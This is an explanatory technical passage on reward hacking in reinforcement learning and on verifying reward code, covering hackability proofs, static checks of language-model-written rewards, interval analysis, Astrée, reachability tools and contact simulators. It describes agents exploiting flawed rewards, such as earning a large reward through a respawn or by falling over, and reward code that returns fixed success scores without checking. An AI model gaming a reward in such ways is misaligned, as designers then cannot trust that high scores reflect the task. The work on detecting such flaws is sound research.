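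A policy's score under either the true reward or the reward in the code is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless one reward is constant or the two rank all policies alike, some change in these frequencies raises the score under the code and lowers the score under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that small changes to a randomized policy can shift its frequencies in every possible direction. So for any randomized policy, there is a slightly different one that the code scores higher and the true reward scores lower.

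This problem remains even if an analyst considers only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

The result changes for a finite set of policies, where small moves from one policy to another are impossible. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the code rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair of rewards is unhackable.

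The same pair of rewards is hackable if policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, which earns 1 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. This second policy averages 0.5 under the coded reward and 1.5 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite order.

Small numerical differences can also determine whether a pair is hackable, even without randomization. Suppose the code gives 1 for each room. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the code scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, 2 to 1, while their true value is lower, 2.5 to 3. The reward code is the same in both cases, so an analyst can tell them apart only by knowing what the designer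 wants.

Potential-based shaping is one of the theorem's exceptions. It shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so adding it to a reward doesn't change how that reward ranks policies or correct any errors in the ranking.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable pair doesn't guarantee a hack, because the opposing policies may differ by a trivial amount or training may never find them. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

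### What tools check in machine-written reward code

Language models now write far more reward code than people are likely to read closely, so automatic checks would help. Most existing checks are basic. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses unit tests to confirm that the code runs and that its output has the right shape and type. Wang, Tang and colleagues run each function on dummy inputs in a restricted sandbox and check it for invalid action numbers and undocumented variables, a step called linting. These checks would miss the function that rewarded walking in circles, because it contained none of these errors.

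*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behavior, finds the same gap. Code-as-Monitor, which generates code to monitor robots, tests that the code runs, but neither it nor a related system, ReKep, checks whether the generated conditions match what the task requires.

The closest thing to a static analysis of rewards comes from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, a collection of 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate desktop and web applications. For each task, one language-model agent builds a starting state and a correctly finished state. A second agent writes the reward code without seeing the first agent's scripts. A program then scans the reward code's text and syntax for six forbidden patterns. These include:

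- setting a variable such as `chart_verified` to True without checking anything
- returning a fixed success score without inspecting the environment
- giving points just because a file exists
- replacing a check with a comment such as "assume X is correct"

A match means the code goes back for revision. The reward must also be exactly 0 in the starting state and 1 in the finished state.

The file rule would catch one version of the empty-answer fault, in which an agent creates an empty file with the right name. But the `in_order` function above matches none of the six patterns, and it returns the required 0 and 1 if the starting state holds an unsorted list and the finished state a sorted one. It would still accept an empty list. The scan can find known mistakes, but a clean result doesn't establish what values the reward takes in other states.

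Later stages might catch what the scan misses. Several language models voted on each task, based partly on the risk of hacking, and rejected about 3,100. A capable agent then attempted the remaining tasks, and a separate model compared the reward with the final screenshot. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks, most of them impossible or trivial.

Other researchers judge reward code by training agents on it. Eureka ranks its candidates this way, using the environment's own measure of success. Wang, Tang and colleagues run short training trials and flag a reward if the average return is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. This rule can catch an agent walking in circles, but it also raises false alarms. In a small test on another grid world, success rose from 71% to 100% when they removed the rule.

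Short trials can also mislead when the agent is still weak. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and compared the results. Rankings from weak agents were unreliable because such agents rarely reach the states where the rewards differ.

For coding tasks, the best evidence comes from trying sample solutions before training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, describes an audit that uses 16 samples per task to predict where weak tests will reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem. The audit can find a wrong program that passes, but it can't prove that none exists.

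The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists counterexample searches and automated structural checks of generated rewards as possible research directions. This is consistent with the apparent lack of a tool that proves properties of reward code for all inputs.

Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the absence, at least for short functions. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python controllers for a simulated steel-rolling mill. They checked all 174 controllers with static analysis, the theorem prover Z3 and automatically generated tests. The checks took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller and proved key safety properties for every one. Reward functions are often about as short and use similar arithmetic.

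But the best controller sometimes stalled under conditions outside the range used to develop it. Neither the reward used in the search nor the proved properties revealed this, because none of the properties required the controller to make progress.

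## Why do bounds over all inputs raise false alarms?

A bound over all inputs can raise a false alarm for two reasons. The analyzer may calculate too roughly and report a reward that the code never returns, or the code may return that reward only for inputs that the environment never produces. A better analysis of the code can remove only the first kind of false alarm.

### Carrying intervals through a program

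The simplest sound way to bound a program's output is *interval analysis*. The analyzer replaces each variable with an interval, its lowest and highest possible values, and carries the intervals through the program one operation at a time. For addition and subtraction the rules are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

Subtracting one range from another pairs the low end of each with the high end of the other, because a difference is largest when the first number is as high as possible and the second as low as possible.

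Suppose a robot earns more as it approaches a goal, plus a bonus of 5 when it is very close:

```python
def reward(d):             # distance to the goal, 0 to 2 meters
    r = 1 - 0.5 * d
    if d < 0.1:
        r = r + 5
    return r
```

The analyzer starts with d in [0, 2], so 0.5 × d and r both lie in [0, 1]. Either branch of the `if` is possible, so it analyzes both. r lies in [5, 6] with the bonus and stays in [0, 1] without it. The analyzer then joins the two results into the smallest interval that contains both, [0, 6].

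The upper bound of 6 is exact, because the code returns 6 at d = 0. But the interval also contains 3, which the code never returns because its rewards are at most 0.95 without the bonus and above 5.95 with it. A designer who asked whether the reward can be 3 would get a false alarm.

A loop may run for hours, so the analyzer can't follow every round. It looks for an interval that one more round doesn't enlarge. Suppose a program keeps a running score that starts at 0, and each round multiplies the score by 0.9 and adds a number between 0 and 2. The score can never exceed 20. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes how the analyzer Astrée tries a list of limits in increasing order. If the list is 10, 100 and 1,000, then 10 fails because 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11, which is above 10. Astrée then tries 100, which works because 0.9 × 100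 + 2 = 92. This bound is sound but five times the true limit, although further passes can tighten it.

### When the analyzer is imprecise

Blanchet and colleagues give a small example of imprecision in interval analysis. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − 0.2x lies in [0, 0.8], but interval analysis computes [0, 1] − [0, 0.2] and gets [−0.2, 1]. To reach −0.2, x would have to be 0 on the left of the minus sign and 1 on the right. Astrée avoids the error by simplifying the expression to 0.8x first, which requires no knowledge of the environment.

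An analyzer can also track facts that link variables. One of Astrée's methods, called octagons, stores facts of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so Astrée applies it only to small groups of variables. In one program, Astrée formed 2,600 groups of about four variables each, and only 400 made the result more precise.

### When the inputs never occur together

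Now suppose that a robot moves along a line and earns its forward speed at each step:

```python
forward_reward = (new_position - old_position) / 0.05
```

A step lasts 0.05 seconds, and both positions lie between −10 and 10 meters. Their difference lies between −20 and 20 meters, so the analyzer divides 20 by 0.05 and reports a reward bound of 400, or 400 meters per second. But the robot can't exceed 3 meters per second, so it moves at most 0.15 meters per step and its reward never exceeds 3.

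The analyzer's bound is correct. For an old position of −10 and a new position of 10, the code returns exactly 400, so no correct analysis of the code over these inputs can give a bound below 400. The analysis doesn't account for the two positions being only one step apart, a fact that comes from the robot's motors and the simulator's physics.

An analyst can use this to decide what to do about an alarm. If running the code on some declared input produces the suspicious reward, a more precise analysis of the code won't help. Somebody has to supply the missing fact, new_position − old_position ≤ 0.15. An octagon can store a fact of this form, and the analyzer would then report 3.

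Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues, in *HybridFluctuat*, describe the same problem with sensors in control software. Analyzers generally represent a sensor's reading by an interval, which is sound but allows a continuously changing quantity to jump instantly from its minimum to its maximum. Bouissou and Martel (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation of the Physical Inputs of Embedded Programs*, likewise write that most analyzers use a constant interval for such inputs and that this approach has proved limited.

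Real reward code has the same form as the robot example. In Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a standard task in which a simulated robot learns to run, the forward reward is the displacement divided by the time between actions, which is 0.05 seconds by default. The documentation lists the position's range as minus infinity to infinity, so the forward reward has no finite bound over the declared inputs. The other reward term is a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of six squared actions. Each action is between −1 and 1, so the penalty can't exceed 0.6 in any simulator. Yet MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Halfcheetah*, a version that returns the two terms separately, declares an infinite range for both.

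Inputs can also be linked within a single moment. Simulators often store an orientation as a *unit quaternion*, four numbers w, x, y and z whose squares add up to 1. For example, Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, uses quaternions for a four-legged robot called Ant. Suppose a reward measures how upright a robot is, from 1 when it stands straight to −1 when it is upside down. Two formulas give this number:

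u = 1 − 2(x² + y²)

u = w² − x² − y² + z²

The two formulas agree for every unit quaternion. But if the analyzer is given only the range −1 to 1 for each component, it computes [−3, 1] for the top formula and [−2, 2] for the bottom one. The bottom formula does return 2 when w and z are 1 and the others are 0, but those four numbers don't describe an orientation, because their squares add up to 2 instead of 1. A designer can therefore halve the upper bound on the reward by choosing the top formula, without changing any reward the robot can earn.

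The code could also enforce the link itself by dividing the bottom formula by the sum of the four squares and returning 0 if that sum is below 0.5. The true maximum over all inputs is then 1. Plain interval analysis divides [−2, 2] by [0.5, 4] and gives [−4, 4]. This false alarm comes only from rough calculation, so a better analysis could remove it.

### How Astrée got from 1,200 alarms to none

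Cousot reported that Astrée ruled out run-time errors in large flight programs with almost no assumptions about the aircraft, which seems hard to reconcile with the robot example.

False alarms were the main obstacle. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, general-purpose analyzers typically raise them on 10% to 20% of a C program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, and someone would have to investigate each one.

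Blanchet and colleagues began with a program that had run for 10 years without a run-time error, so they could presume its alarms were false. They traced some alarms to their cause, improved the analyzer and ran it again. A single improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms. On their main program, which had 132,000 lines of C, the original analyzer raised 1,200 false alarms. The improved analyzer raised 11, and 3 on some versions of the program. According to École Normale Supérieure, in November 2003 Astrée proved that the A340's primary flight control software, also 132,000 lines long, had no run-time errors, and it raised no false alarms.

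The drop from 1,200 to 11 came from better analysis of the code, but the original analyzer already used an important fact about the environment, that the system can run continuously only for a limited time. Plain interval analysis had warned that many counters of external events might overflow. Each counter rises at most once per clock cycle, so these overflows can't happen within the time limit. The limit isn't in the code, so users have to supply it, along with ranges for a few hardware registers.

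In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe how engineers at Airbus used the analyzer of that name. Their program had about 200,000 lines, and they configured Astrée to assume that its main loop would run at most 3.6 million times, or 10 hours at 10 milliseconds per iteration. The first analysis raised 467 alarms. Changing how often the analyzer widened its intervals left 327. Many of these came from one interpolation function, and making Astrée analyze each value of a table index separately left 11.

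At least one of those 11 alarms was true. The program checks that two hardware registers each hold at least 25, then divides by their sum. But the division reads the registers again, and the hardware may have changed them since the check, so the sum can be zero. Astrée found this fault because it treats two readings of the same register as unrelated. In the robot example, treating two positions as unrelated produced only a false alarm.

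### Why a reward maximum is a harder target

A proof that a number can't overflow can use a very imprecise bound. A single-precision number overflows at about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a bound that is a million times too high will usually do. Astrée can therefore work through a short list of limits, because any limit large enough to hold is good enough. A bound of 400 would prove that the robot's reward never overflows, but it is useless to a designer who wants to know whether the robot can earn more than 3.

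Programmers can also write control software to survive bad inputs. Reward code is different because its output is supposed to depend on what happens in the environment. A bound that ignores the environment will be tight only if the code itself limits the reward.

Reward code also has no equivalent of the program that ran for 10 years. It is often new, and a learning agent will look for inputs that earn unusually high rewards, so an analyst can't presume that an alarm is false. The C standard and the machine determine what counts as a run-time error, but a designer has to decide which rewards are too high.

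Reward code is short, and the analyzer's approximations should be a minor problem in ten lines of arithmetic. Most false alarms about rewards therefore probably come from inputs the environment can't produce, and a better analyzer can't remove those.

### Assumptions and missed hacks

The standard remedy is to write the missing fact as a *precondition*, an assumption about the environment that the analyzer takes as true when the code starts. For the robot, the precondition that the two positions differ by at most 0.15 meters lowers the bound from 400 to 3. Delmas and Souyris similarly added the assumption in Astrée that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1.

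Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, distinguish facts about the environment from hints about how to carry out the analysis. Astrée checks the hints, so a bad hint can't make a proof wrong. An analysis of the code alone doesn't check the facts. If a fact is wrong, the precondition that states it can turn a warning about a real hack into a proof that no hack exists.

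If the robot falls over at −10 meters and the game respawns it at 10 meters, the code returns a reward of 400 for that step. The table shows what a designer who wants no reward above 5 would learn under each of three assumptions.

| Assumed movement per step | Reward bound | If the robot can only run | If a respawn can move it 20 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything between −10 and 10 m | 400 | False alarm | True alarm |
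| At most 1 m | 20 | False alarm | Alarm, but the bound is wrong |
| At most 0.15 m | 3 | Correctly no alarm | Missed hack |

Assuming 1 meter as a safety margin would cover a robot that a contact error throws at 10 meters per second, but not the respawn, and it would still raise a false alarm if the robot can only run. Ariane 5's engineers likewise relied on a margin that had been large enough for the previous rocket.

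The respawn's value to an agent depends on the whole episode. Without discounting, the intermediate positions cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and the return is the total displacement divided by 0.05. A robot that travels from −10 to 10 therefore earns 400 whether it runs or respawns. But running takes 134 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the run is worth only about 221, while an immediate respawn is still worth 400. An agent that hasn't learned to run can also earn the 400 by falling over.

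A designer could avoid the assumption by clipping each step's reward to between −3 and 3. The code alone then guarantees a bound of 3 per step in every environment. However, clipping creates a new hack because the positions no longer cancel. Suppose a robot that falls at the far end respawns at the start instead. It can earn 400 by running 20 meters, lose only 3 when it respawns, and run again. In 1,000 steps it can collect more than 2,900, whereas the unclipped code never gives more than 400 in total.

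Resets can break the same assumption in environments without respawns. By default, the robot-learning toolkit mjlab resets a finished environment immediately and returns the first observation of the next episode, according to its *Changelog*. If a wrapper computed the reward from successive observations, it would count the reset as movement. A robot that had run from 0 to 10 meters would receive −200 on its last step, cancelling all the reward it had earned. An option added in April 2026 returns the true final observation.

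Dismissing one alarm can also hide another. Souyris and Delmas give the example of a program that computes 1/x on two consecutive lines, where x may be zero. Astrée warns only about the first line, because it assumes that the program stops there if x is zero. An engineer who wrongly dismisses that warning gets no warning about the second line. Souyris and Delmas therefore insist that engineers investigate every alarm until a more precise analysis removes it or they prove that the error can't occur in the real environment.

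Wrong assumptions have undermined proofs about other kinds of software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers and that their developers had proved correct. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, all caused by violated assumptions, and none in the protocols that the proofs covered. One server relied on a single network read to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. Another accepted duplicate messages because its algorithm was designed for a reliable network, so old data could overwrite new data.

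The sample was small, with only three systems, all research prototypes. But the bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines where verified code met unverified code, so the assumptions are easier to test than the whole system. The researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For the robot, a test could compare the two positions at every training step and report any difference above 0.15 meters. It would reveal the respawn only after an agent had triggered it.

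## What has been proved by analyzing a program together with its physical environment?

Researchers have proved that particular controllers keep small physical systems within safe limits. In recent competitions between analysis tools, the largest systems had 12 state variables, and the proofs covered at most 20 seconds of motion. Control software is the best-studied case of closed-loop analysis, so these results give a rough idea of what an analyst could hope to prove about reward code. But each proof applies to one fixed controller, while an analysis of reward code has to cover every policy that training might find.

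### Turning the physical system into a program

In 2005, Cousot proposed that engineers also convert their model of the physical system into code. The model is usually a set of differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change. Discretizing the equations replaces continuous motion with short time steps, producing a program that can be analyzed together with the controller. Engineers already test controllers in simulations, but these may use different time steps and rounding from the final control program. Cousot argued that a joint analysis would remove these differences and find sets of reachable states that are hard to find by testing. The paper outlines the approach but does not test it.

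In reinforcement learning, somebody has already done the conversion, because a simulator is a discretized physical model.

In 2008, Feron and Alegre worked through a small example, the mass on a spring from the first section. Their two programs together have four variables that persist from one step to the next, two inside the controller plus the mass's position and speed. They found an *invariant*, a set of states that no step can leave, in the shape of an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere, here in four dimensions). If the controller's variables start at zero and the mass starts at rest, the ellipsoid includes starting positions up to about 3.1 meters from the spring's resting point.

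Every position in the ellipsoid is within 5 meters of the resting point, and one step of the proof depends on this. The mass therefore never moves farther than that. A reward of 1 per meter of displacement could never exceed 5 under this controller, although the reward code itself has no limit.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, an assumption Feron and Alegre call obviously false for a real computer. It also applies to the program that simulates the spring, which differs slightly from an ideal spring. As printed, that program has coefficients with four decimals, and without the controller its simulated mass gains about 1% in energy every second.

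Ellipsoids suit this kind of problem well. In *Using Ellipsoidal Domains to Analyze Control Systems Software*, Alegre, Feron and Pande (2009) note that a linear system has an invariant ellipsoid exactly when it is stable. They find the ellipsoid by solving a matrix equation. A separate interval for each variable is simpler, but the intervals tend to grow until they cover the entire state space.

### Following a set of states

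Most physical systems aren't linear, so analysts usually follow a set of states forward in time instead:

1. Start with a set that contains every allowed starting state.
2. Run the controller's code on the whole set to find every command it might give.
3. Push the states and commands through the differential equations for one control period, and enlarge the result by a proven limit on the calculation error.
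4. Check whether the new set overlaps the forbidden states. If it doesn't, return to step 2.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, explain why computing reachable sets step by step is sound. The first set contains every possible starting state. If one set contains every state the system can be in at that time, the next set contains every state it can be in one step later. The analysis can stop when it reaches the time limit or when a new set lies inside the sets already covered, in which case the result holds for all time.

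If no set overlaps the forbidden states, the answer is "proven". Otherwise the answer is "unknown", which can mean either that the system is unsafe or that the sets are too large.

The sets can grow even when the real system's possible states don't spread out. Suppose an ideal mass on a spring swings freely, with no controller. If we plot its position in meters against its velocity in meters per second, its state moves around a circle once every 6.28 seconds. If the position starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and the velocity between −0.1 and 0.1, the possible states form a small square on the plot, and after one full swing they form the same square again.

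An analyzer that uses intervals can store only upright boxes. If it takes eight steps per swing, each step turns the box by 45 degrees, and the analyzer has to enclose the tilted box in an upright one that is 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps the box is 16 times its original width, and the analyzer allows positions from −0.6 to 2.6, although the mass never gets beyond about 1.1. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the box is about 500 times its original width after one swing. Shorter steps therefore make the bound much worse here, although they make most simulations more accurate. This widening is called the *wrapping effect*, and analyzers reduce it by using shapes that can tilt or bend.

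Nonlinear equations add another source of growth. An analyzer typically replaces a difficult function with a polynomial and adds the largest possible error. A wider set makes the polynomial less accurate, so the analyzer adds a larger error, which makes the next set wider. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. A Taylor polynomial of degree 10, which fits best near x = 0, gives a range of values about 30 million times too wide. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives a range 1.3 times too wide. Switching to Chebyshev polynomials was enough to change some of their results from "unknown" to "proven".

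### Water tanks and a spacecraft

HybridFluctuat, the analyzer by Bouissou and colleagues, applies this procedure to real C code. An engineer marks the places where the program reads a sensor or sends a command. When the analyzer reaches a sensor reading, it computes an interval guaranteed to contain the true solution of the differential equations at that time, and passes this interval to the program. A command changes the equations from that time on.

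In one experiment, a controller had to keep the water in two connected tanks between safe levels. The starting levels could be anywhere in [3, 8] for the first tank and [4, 7] for the second. HybridFluctuat proved that the levels stay within [2.4, 8.5] and [3.5, 7.8]. To keep each set of possible levels small, it divided the starting ranges into pieces 0.1 wide, which made 1,500 combinations. The analysis took an hour. With a third tank whose starting level could vary by 4, the same method would need 60,000 combinations, or 40 hours if each took as long as before. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes this "curse of dimensionality" as a general weakness of reachability analysis.

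Bouissou and colleagues also analyzed a heating system that could run the heaters in only some rooms at once. All rooms started at exactly 20 degrees, but the heaters' power, the outside temperature and the other parameters could each be off by 10%. HybridFluctuat took 28 seconds to prove that no room falls below 11.5 degrees.

Their largest case was part of the safety software for the Automated Transfer Vehicle, a European cargo spacecraft. The simplified program had about 400 lines of C, and they modeled the spacecraft's motion with a differential equation in seven variables. The analysis was hard because the spacecraft is unstable without its controller. It showed that, from a single starting point, the spacecraft moves toward its intended safe orientation during the first 50 seconds. They couldn't prove with HybridFluctuat that it does so from other starting points or that it stays in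 that orientation.

These results concern the true solutions of the equations, which an engineer with real water tanks needs. In a simulator, the agent's reward depends on the states the simulator computes, errors included, so an analysis of reward hacks needs to cover those states instead. For example, a proof that an ideal spring conserves energy would not rule out an agent that gains speed from the simulator's rounding. Xie and Alanwar analyze the formula that computes each time step, which they describe as "the map a simulator executes". They would have to add another error term to cover the true motion as well, but an analyst checking reward code can leave that term out.

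### Neural networks as controllers

Since 2019, researchers have compared verification tools on neural-network controllers in an annual competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. All the networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows seven of the tasks. A tool counts only if it proved the property for the full set of starting states.

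| Task | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | Tools that proved it | Analysis time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 4 | 0.1 to 3 s |
| Drive a simple car to a target | 4 | 10 s | 50 | 3 | 7 to 11 s |
| Keep a double pendulum within limits | 4 | 1 s | 20 | 2 | 67 s and 14 min |
| Steer a robot around an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 2 | 2 and 7 min |
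| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | 2 | 33 s and 58 min |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | 0 | |
| Dock a spacecraft at a safe speed | 4 | 40 s | 40 | 0 | |

A task's difficulty depends on more than its number of variables. Two tools handled the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, but none fully handled the pole on a cart, which has four. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the pole is difficult because its controller acts so often, which gives the sets more chances to grow. The tool CORA proved the pole's property for starting ranges 40% as wide in each variable, but those contain less than 3% of the original volume. Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove the quadrotor's property only for ranges a hundred times narrower in six variables, which contain a trillionth of the original volume.

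Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking task to its safety rule, since the motion and the controller are fairly simple. The rule allows a higher speed at a greater distance, and computing both requires square roots. Reward code often contains formulas like this, so adding it to a closed-loop analysis may take a lot of computation even when the code is short. But the rule may not fully explain the difficulty, because CORA's set of reachable states also exploded over time while simulated runs looked stable.

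Tools are better at finding violations. In one benchmark, an airplane with 12 variables has a controller that breaks its limits, and three tools each showed this in under 7 seconds. CORA first tries random simulations. If one breaks the rule, CORA repeats that run with guaranteed error bounds, since an ordinary simulation might be wrong. An analyst could confirm a suspected reward hack in the same way.

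Details outside the controller and the physics, such as how often the controller acts, can reverse a result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into its safe range in time. The fourth, immrax, found that the same controller fails. Immrax models the controller as acting continuously, whereas the benchmark's controller acts every 0.05 seconds. In reinforcement learning, wrapper code often sets how many simulator steps pass between actions, so an analysis has to include the wrapper.

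Progress between 2025 and 2026 was slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same benchmarks and hardware as the 2026 report, and the tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same tasks. They mainly got faster. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett report a new method that significantly improves on earlier tools, but they still call scalability "the central obstacle".

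These systems are also much simpler than many robot-learning tasks. The MotrixLab hand from the first section has far more variables, and its fingers constantly touch and release a cube. Contact changes the forces abruptly, and few ARCH-COMP benchmarks include such changes. In the competition's separate category for nonlinear systems, only two of the seven problems involve switching between modes, according to that category's *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026).

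### One controller or every policy

Let f(x, a) be the state that follows state x after action a. If a fixed controller π chooses the actions, an analyst computes each new set of states from the current set X as

{f(x, π(x)) : x in X}.

To cover every policy, the analyst has to allow every action in every state:

{f(x, a) : x in X, a any allowed action}.

The second formula contains no neural network, which removes one of the main difficulties in the competition. The resulting bound holds over R, the set of reachable states introduced in the first section.

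However, the sets become much larger because more states can actually be reached. A good controller pulls different states toward the same target, which shrinks the sets and offsets some of the analyzer's errors. An agent may instead drive states farther apart. Suppose an agent can push Feron and Alegre's mass with a force of at most 1 newton in either direction, and the mass weighs 1 kilogram and starts at rest. A constant push moves it at most 2 meters from its resting point. But if the agent reverses the push at the end of each swing, the mass swings 2 meters farther each time. After ten oscillations, about 63 seconds, it gets 40 meters away. Feron and Alegre's proof that the mass stays within 5 meters is correct, but it applies only to their controller. With a reward of 1 per meter, the agent would earn 40 on a step for which that proof guarantees at most 5.

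A proof about one trained policy bounds the reward only over V, the states the policy visits. Unlike a log of test runs, the proof covers every starting state in the given set, but further training makes it out of date as quickly as the log.

Existing tools could in principle analyze every policy by treating the agent's actions as disturbances, which can take any value in a given set at each step under Akinwande and colleagues' definition of a system. But the benchmarks contain only small disturbances. In the simple-car task, the disturbance lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001, and JuliaReach assumes that it stays constant during a run. An agent's actions often cover a motor's full range and can change at every step.

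One of the 12 benchmarks does require an aircraft to stay safe over ten steps whatever its pilot chooses. A collision-avoidance system advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can often choose among three accelerations. Some tools can't check all the choices efficiently, so the organizers allow two simpler versions, in which the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. At a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the aircraft is safe in the first version and unsafe in the second. Even the second might miss the most dangerous sequence of choices, because an acceleration that looks safer now could lead to worse advice later.

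The choice between analyzing every policy and analyzing one controller also affects how well an analysis can detect loops. An analyst can add the total reward so far to the state as a variable, so that a bound on this variable is a bound on the return. In the earlier example of a robot that earns 1 for each step toward its goal, a sound analysis of every policy over 100 steps would give a maximum of at least 59. The direct route earns 11, so the difference would alert the designer to the loop. An analysis of a controller that always takes the direct route would give 11, which would not reveal the loop.

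## Why are contact simulators so hard to analyze?

Contact simulators are hard to analyze because bodies switch abruptly between touching, sliding and separating, and because the simulator's code computes something slightly different from the physics it models. The closest proofs published since 2023 cover four or five state variables and one contact at a time, while a robot hand turning a cube involves many state variables and many simultaneous contacts. By contrast, a short program can list every reachable state in a small grid world.

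### One step of a simulation

A typical simulator computes each time step in four stages:

1. Find every pair of bodies that touch or nearly touch, along with the contact point, the direction in which the surfaces face each other, and the gap between them.
2. Set up equations for how a force at each contact would change the motion at every contact.
3. Solve these equations for the contact forces.
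4. Use the forces to update the velocities, and the new velocities to update the positions.

Most of the difficulty lies in solving for the forces. Under hard contact, each contact has to satisfy the *complementarity condition*:

gap ≥ 0, force ≥ 0, gap × force = 0.

In other words, bodies can't overlap, they can push but not pull, and they push only while they touch. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) applies the condition to the gap at the end of the step. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball is 1 millimeter above the floor, a step lasts 4 milliseconds, and without contact the ball would move down at 0.5 meters per second. It would travel 2 millimeters and end up inside the floor, so the force can't be zero. The final gap must then be zero, so the ball must move at 0.25 meters per second, and slowing it that much takes a force of 62.5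 newtons. If its speed without contact were 0.2 meters per second, the ball would still be above the floor at the end of the step, so the force would be zero.

Friction adds a sideways force, which can't exceed the pushing force times a friction coefficient μ. If a force within this limit can prevent sideways motion, the contact sticks. Otherwise it slides, and friction opposes the motion with the maximum force.

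The solver has to work out which contacts are open, sticking or sliding at the same time as it computes the forces. If it approximates the friction limit by flat surfaces, this becomes a *linear complementarity problem*. Lemke's algorithm, a standard method for such problems, has a worst-case complexity of order 2ⁿ for n unknowns, according to *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026). With friction, the problem can also have several solutions or none, as *Consensus Complementarity Control for Multi-Contact MPC* (2023) notes.

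MuJoCo avoids this by dropping the strict complementarity condition. It chooses the contact forces f that minimize

½ fᵀ(A + R)f + fᵀ(a_free − a_ref)

within the friction limits. Here A describes how contact forces accelerate the contacts, and a_free is the acceleration without those forces. The target a_ref is the damped-spring acceleration from the section on impossible states. R is always positive and makes the contact soft. For one contact without friction, the answer is

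f = max(0, (a_ref − a_free)/(A + R)).

A larger R gives a weaker force, so bodies sink further into each other. The minimization always has exactly one solution, which removes the ambiguity of hard contact. But the max in the formula still switches between pushing and not pushing, and friction still has three cases, so an analyzer must handle switching in soft simulators too.

### Counting the cases

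If each of ten contacts can be open, sticking or sliding, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations in one step and about 3.5 billion possible sequences over two steps. At 4 milliseconds per step, one second of simulation takes 250 steps, and the number of possible sequences has 1,193 digits.

Most of these combinations are impossible because the contacts on a rigid object can't move independently. *Passive Static Equilibrium with Frictional Contacts and Application to Grasp Stability Analysis* (2018) considers a flat object with m contacts, each of which can stick or slip in either direction. That gives 3ᵐ combinations, but the number consistent with rigid motion grows only with the square of m. In three dimensions, one object usually has 50 to 400 possible combinations, including different directions of sliding, according to *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous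 Manipulation in 3D* (2021).

These results are much more useful for analyzing a single step than a whole episode. Even with only 400 options per step, the number of possible sequences over one second has 651 digits. The counts also apply to a single object, whereas a robot hand has many parts that move relative to each other.

However, an analyzer doesn't have to follow every sequence. If a set of states is so narrow that a finger presses firmly on a cube in all of them, one case is enough. The cases multiply when the set is wide, as it is likely to be when the analysis allows every action at every step.

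An analyzer can merge cases to limit their number, but this makes the sets less accurate. Suppose a ball falls at 1 meter per second and bounces back at the same speed, and its starting height is slightly uncertain. At some moment the ball may be falling or rising. An analyzer that merges these two cases into one interval gets every velocity from −1 to 1, including 0. If the reward code rewards keeping the ball still, the analyzer will raise a false alarm.

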